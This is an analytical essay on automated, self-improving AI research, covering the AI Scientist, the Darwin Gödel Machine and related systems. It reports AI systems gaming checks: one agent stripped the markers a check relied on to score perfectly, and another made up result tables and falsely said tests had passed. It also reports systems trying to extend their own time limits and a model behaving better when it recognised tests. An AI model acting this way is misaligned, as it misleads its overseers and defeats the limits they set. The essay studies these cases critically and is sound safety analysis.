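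The three methods that Clune cites for making AI safer fit this pattern. Their programs can check whether an attack obtained a password or a model solved a puzzle, so automation works well for these tasks. The methods would help much less in deciding what a well-aligned system should do when its instructions conflict.

Lermen also estimates that a thousand people reading full-time could read about one part in 10,000 of what 10,000 automated AI researchers write. If each AI researcher produces 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, together they write about a trillion tokens a day, while the thousand people read roughly 100 million words. But human science does not depend on anyone reading everything either, and spot checks may be enough when the researchers are honest.

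Lermen cites evidence that makes it harder to take that honesty for granted. When Anthropic looked inside its Claude Mythos Preview model during tests, it found signs that the model recognised a test in 29% of the transcripts, though the model's output mentioned this in only about 1%. Suppressing the internal signal made the model behave somewhat worse, for example by cooperating with harmful instructions. Spot checks may also become rarer, because people tend to stop double-checking an automated process once its first results look right.

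This matters for Clune's third reason because his methods look for faults by testing a model. If the model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, it looks safer than it is. Clune's essay does not mention that possibility. Researchers could partly check for this by planting known faults in the model and counting how many the search finds.

### Alternatives to an autonomous loop

Weston and Foerster want people and AI to do AI research together, which they call co-improvement. Developers would train and test models specifically to work with human researchers on choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors. Weston and Foerster expect this to be safer, because people can steer at every step, and faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things.

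The argument about speed may not last, because Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and at some point waiting for a person would slow the work down. They also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Their approach therefore leads to the same end as Clune's, and mainly affects how much people understand and decide along the way. Their position paper has no experiments, but Anthropic's supervised use of Claude resembles what they describe and has apparently sped up the company's research.

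Bengio's alternative is a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, describes a system with two parts. One would produce theories that might explain the available data and assign each a probability. The other would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are. Scientists could use the system to plan experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent, by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if the chance was too high.

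If that worked, people could have some of the cures Clune hopes for without building an AI that pursues aims in the world. Keeping the AI from becoming an agent would be difficult, though. Clune's own research shows that it takes little code to turn a model that answers questions into one, and companies would have a commercial reason to write that code. Clune has advised Bengio's LawZero, but his essay discusses neither Scientist AI nor co-improvement.

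Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, opposes full autonomy. The ABC News report quotes him calling it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". His reason is that AI works much faster than people, so research accelerates as AI does more of it. That is a reason to keep people involved even if it slows progress, which Weston and Foerster hope to avoid.

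### How near it is

Some sceptics doubt that a runaway loop is close. Salvaggio points out that recent gains have come largely from training on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as code and mathematics. A program can't check the choice of a research question in the same way. He also expects a closed loop to converge on the same few ideas. Open-ended algorithms keep archives of varied solutions to avoid this, so his second objection is weaker against Clune's approach than against a simple loop.

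Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026). They gave agents the questions from unpublished human papers and had the original authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start over. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

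John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes a similar view in the ABC News report. Researchers have tried for years to use AI models to train and improve new ones, and Thickstun says these efforts have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Aguirre replies that companies are now much closer to such leaps.

In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, Schlak (2026) reports that Clune told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* in July that self-improving AI has about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. Clune compares it to image generation a decade ago, when the pictures were poor but soon became realistic, and says solutions to all the remaining obstacles exist and need only refinement. Lermen cites a bolder estimate from Jack Clark of Anthropic, who sees a 60% chance that AI research will run with no human involvement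 by the end of 2028.

Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that two gaps remain: people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and the AI cannot reliably judge whether its changes are good. Clune's work has made progress on the first gap, since OMNI-EPIC invents its own tasks. But OMNI-EPIC still has the second gap, since the results of its automatic success check often differed from people's judgments.

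The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 could not run the whole research process alone. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that progress has already sped up with people still in charge. Some objections would remain even if self-improving AI were far off. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, dismisses the runaway loop but thinks the race towards it makes companies careless. Clune's forecast implies an even chance that safeguards for self-improving AI will have to work by mid-2031.

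## What the AI Scientist and Darwin Gödel Machine papers show about safety

The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine are the clearest attempts by Clune and his colleagues to have AI do AI research. In both, AI-generated code worked against limits the researchers had set. The AI Scientist wrote code to extend its own time limits, and an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by disabling part of the check on its work. The researchers disclosed both episodes and reported no harm outside the experiments.

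### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist uses language models to carry out machine-learning research and write it up. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, gave the program a small working experiment to start from, such as code that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare. It then goes through four phases:

1. A language model proposes research ideas, scores them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and stores them in an archive. It searches the scientific literature and drops ideas that are too close to published work.
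2. A coding assistant called Aider plans experiments, changes the code and runs it, for up to five rounds. If a run fails or takes too long, Aider gets the error message and up to four more attempts.
3. Aider writes the paper section by section from its notes and plots, and the program looks up references.
4. Another model reviews the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading conference. Its review can guide the next round of ideas.

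The AI Scientist produced papers for less than $15 each. In a test on 500 real submissions, its automated reviewer had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. But it accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in an earlier experiment accepted 17%. A program that learned from the automated reviews would be rewarded for much weak work.

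Some of the papers were also misleading. An early version of the instructions told the program to always include certain follow-up tests, and it sometimes made up a whole table of results for tests it had not run. A few of its ideas for language models scored better by leaking the text the model was supposed to predict. This is objective hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without solving the problem it was meant to measure. Lu and colleagues advised readers to treat the papers as hints to follow up.

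They also acknowledged that the program had "minimal direct sandboxing", and they described what happened as a result:

- In one run, the program wrote code that relaunched itself, and the processes multiplied until people stepped in.
- In another, it saved a copy of its work at every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.
- When experiments ran over the time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.
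- It occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries.

The relaunching and the saved files look like ordinary programming mistakes. The attempts to extend the time limit are more worrying, because the program tried to change a rule that kept it from finishing its task. This doesn't show that the model understood what the limit was for, but a program that edits one limit in order to finish may do the same to a limit that protects people. The paper doesn't report how many attempts there were, so readers can't tell from it how common the behaviour was.

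Lu and colleagues recommended running the program in a container, limiting its internet access to the literature database and capping its storage. These standard precautions would have contained most of the problems, and a time limit enforced outside the code the program could edit would have dealt with the rest.

The missing guardrails also had benefits. The researchers had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates, and the AI Scientist caught and fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. The same freedom to change code allowed both the repairs and the incidents, much as Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman had warned in 2020.

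Lu and colleagues worried more about later versions of the AI Scientist. They warned that if one had access to laboratories where robots carry out biology experiments, it could create a dangerous virus or poison before anyone intervened, even if its overseer had never intended it. They called on the field to "immediately prioritize" learning how to align these systems. In the same paper, they said they aimed to use the process to produce self-improving AI in a closed loop.

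### Peer review and the *Nature* paper

The second version needs no starting code from people. It searches a branching tree of experiments, trying several variations at once, repairing some that fail and developing the most promising. Lu, Lu and colleagues tested it by submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, and published the results in *Nature* in March 2026 as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*.

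The researchers picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit them. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones, and could decline to review such papers. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it because they had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three, whatever the reviewers decided.

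The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the other two papers did not meet its standard. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The result was still an advance on the 2024 version, whose papers had mostly been judged by an automated system. Lu and colleagues also found that newer models produced better papers, which suggests that the low bar of this test is a poor guide to what the same design could do now.

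The University of British Columbia's research ethics board approved the study. Its approval covered the treatment of the participants, who were the human reviewers, and not whether the program's code could do damage.

The preprint has four paragraphs on safe code execution, misuse and dangerous research. The *Nature* article has one paragraph on ethics, mostly about peer review, credit and jobs. It includes dangerous experiments in a list of risks and refers readers to the supplement for more on them. In another sentence, it calls for more research to ensure that open-ended AI "proceeds safely and in alignment with human values". Neither the article nor its methods section mentions the runaway processes or the attempts to extend time limits. The methods section gives time limits of one or two hours per experiment, depending on the version, but describes no sandbox.

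*Nature* articles are short and leave much to their supplements, so the difference in space given to safety is weak evidence that the researchers cared less about it. But someone who reads only the better-known paper will not learn that the program once tried to change its own limits.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test, in which the system changes the program, measures how well it performs and keeps the result. Clune was one of the paper's two senior authors.

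The machine starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, and those that already have many working descendants are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own tests, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The result is a new agent.
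3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to larger sets.
4. The program archives the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

In ADAS, a fixed meta agent writes all the other agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that solves the coding tasks also rewrites itself, so getting better at coding should make it better at the next rewrite. Zhang and colleagues state that this assumes a higher benchmark score means greater skill at self-modification.

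Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Both results are now dated, since the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. The improvements were practical, such as replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best.

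Two comparisons showed that self-modification and the archive both mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, as in ADAS, progress soon tapered off. When the program had no archive and always modified the latest working version, a bad change made later improvement harder. On SWE-bench, performance dipped twice along the final agent's line of descent, and a program that kept only the best agent would have discarded those weaker ancestors.

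Zhang and colleagues took more precautions than the AI Scientist's developers had:

- They ran every agent in a sandbox with limited network access and no means of changing the host computer.
- They set strict limits on time and computing resources.
- They confined the changes to the agent's own Python code and the goal to coding benchmarks.
- They monitored the changes and kept a full record, so that they could trace or undo any of them.
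- They did not use the resulting agents on real software projects.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But it warns that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement "could amplify misalignment over successive generations", and that repeated changes could make the code too complicated for people to understand.

### A perfect score without a solution

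The Darwin Gödel Machine paper's most useful evidence about safety is in an appendix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes falsely reported using a tool when its input was very long. In one case it wrote that it had run six software tests and all had passed, although it had run none. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the Darwin Gödel Machine could evolve an agent that stopped doing this.

The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool, so markers in the model's ordinary text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding fake calls and, if it made none, up to one more for using real tools every time. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from them.

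In 150 rounds, one line of agents made real progress. It got better at detecting fake tool calls, then tried ways of dealing with them, such as deleting them from the output. Its best agent scored 1.67. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent, by removing the markers the check relied on. The model could still make up tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

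A comment in the altered code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format. Someone skimming it might have taken it for tidying up, and people noticed the problem only because they looked beyond the score. The experiment doesn't establish whether the model was trying to cheat. Either way, the program would tend to build on the false solution rather than the partial one, because high-scoring agents are more likely to become parents.

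Zhang and colleagues add that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code. They give no rates and the experiment was small, so it can't show how much hiding the code helps. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the checking code, though out of the agent's reach, relied on evidence from code that the agent could rewrite. A safer design would record tool use outside the agent.

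The sandbox made no difference here because the agent didn't break through any barrier. The experiment allowed it to edit its own code, and its edit defeated a safety measure. A sandbox protects the rest of the computer, but it doesn't test the quality of an agent that leaves it.

### Whether the work was ever unsafe

Zhang and colleagues write that they are confident their work "was never unsafe", but that scaled-up versions could be. The first claim is reasonable if it means these agents were unlikely to do damage. They ran on fairly weak models, in a sandbox, on a narrow task, and people could inspect what they did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety of the experiments partly to the limits of the models available at the time, and that protection was bound to weaken as models improved.

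Zhang and colleagues proposed letting the machine rewrite its training script and so change the underlying model, which stayed frozen throughout. They also proposed letting it change the search process, including how it chooses parents. They left out both extensions mainly because of the computing required, not because they judged them too dangerous. They also suggested keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it could evaluate and halt the rest.

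In March 2026, two of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper's five authors, Jenny Zhang and Clune, released *Hyperagents* with six other researchers (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that the Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed, handwritten procedure for telling agents what to improve. They combined the agent that solves tasks and the agent that proposes changes into one program that can rewrite both. Clune gave feedback on the method and the manuscript.

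The new system learned to improve agents in general, not only on its current task. It wrote itself a memory for lessons from earlier rounds and a way to track which changes had helped. The researchers took the part that proposes changes, as it had developed in runs on paper reviewing and robotics, and used it to build agents that grade mathematical proofs. Within 50 rounds it raised their accuracy from zero to about 62%, while the original version typically achieved no gain. The starting score of zero exaggerates the progress, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format.

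The underlying models stayed frozen, and in the main experiments the methods for choosing parents and scoring agents were fixed too. Zhang and colleagues say that keeping these parts fixed improves safety and stability. But they report preliminary experiments in which the system improves how parents are chosen, and they call further work in this direction promising. They kept the final test questions from the agents but acknowledge that this does not stop an agent from gaming the scores it trains on. They expect safeguards such as sandboxing to become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as these systems grow more capable.

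Other work changes the models themselves. *SIA* (2026) describes an agent that can either rewrite its code or update a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a language model writes a program that directly edits the model's own weights, a step earlier systems left to a standard training algorithm. So self-improving systems no longer all share the frozen model that was one of the firmest limits on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

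### Improving the evaluator too

If agents learn to exploit a fixed test, one answer is to improve the test along with the agents. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, a collaboration between the University of Cambridge, NVIDIA and other partners that did not involve Clune. "Red Queen" refers to the hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

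The search runs in stages. During each stage, one fixed evaluator grades the agents while rival evaluators compete on a separate set of examples with trusted answers, such as proofs that people have graded. At the end of the stage, the best rival replaces the evaluator if it does better on those examples, and the program then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. If *Q* is an evaluator's true accuracy on the trusted examples and each estimate of it is off by at most *η*, a replacement can lower accuracy on those examples by at most 2*η*, or *Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2*η*.

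On DeepSWE, a harder coding benchmark, the method's best agent passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% with a fixed evaluator. Both ran on GPT-6 Astra, which is far more capable than the models used in the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

The experiment on scientific papers bears more directly on objective hacking. A reviewer that was evolved without the new method accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the real decisions.

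This corrects a bias that people had already found and could measure. It would help less against an unexpected trick like the missing markers, unless the trusted examples exposed it. The method also ranks agents by a cautious estimate of their success rate, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution after *S* successes and *F* failures. Three successes out of three give 0.47, and 30 out of 30 give 0.91. This makes the search less likely to favor an agent because of a few lucky successes, but it doesn't guard against a cheat that works every time.

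The table compares what each design allows to change.

| System | Agent's code | How it proposes changes | Evaluator | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Changes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Changes | Partly fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | Changes | Changes | Fixed | Fixed |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Changes | Changes | Changes, but must pass a fixed test | Fixed |

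*The Red Queen hypothesis*, from the University of Cambridge, calls the work preliminary. Iacob and colleagues' ethics statement addresses the risk that generated papers could flood peer review, and they submitted none of theirs.

### *AI Finds A Way*

In August 2026 Clune returned to the subject of his 2018 collection of surprises from digital evolution. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 accounts from across machine learning, 16 of them new, covering the work of more than 100 researchers. Clune is the last-named author, and the paper lists Recursive as one of his affiliations. The collection concentrates on surprises that came up during other research and mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model will misbehave.

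In one account, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack was supposed to find a character called the Oracle. It stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters change appearance at random. When one looked like the Oracle, the game's scoring code counted the task as done.

Another example concerns Rainbow Teaming, one of the methods Clune cites for making AI safer. Its first version used a model to score how unsafe each answer was. Like the models being tested, this scorer could be fooled. The search found prompts that made it rate safe answers as unsafe, and filled its archive with attacks that did not work. The researchers fixed the problem by having a judge compare two answers instead.

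Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models have not fixed these failures and can "supercharge" them, because a system that knows more about the world can find more ways to exploit a badly chosen goal. They even say that if a system can achieve its goal by reaching outside its sandbox, "it will do so". A collection of surprising cases can't support a prediction that strong, and one of their own cases is evidence against it. An agent learning to play Minecraft collected rewards for items it had never made, but a version trained only on the opening minutes of human play, when people make basic tools properly, did not do this.

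They conclude that the same creativity can speed up science if people give it well-defined goals, check the results rigorously and keep human judgement involved. In one account from fusion research, for example, a program learned to hold superheated gas steady in a reactor by using magnetic coils in a way that no engineer would have chosen. The physicists asked the researchers never to do it again, because the strain might have broken the machine. The researchers removed those coils from the program's control and retrained it, and the new version kept the gas steady without the strain.
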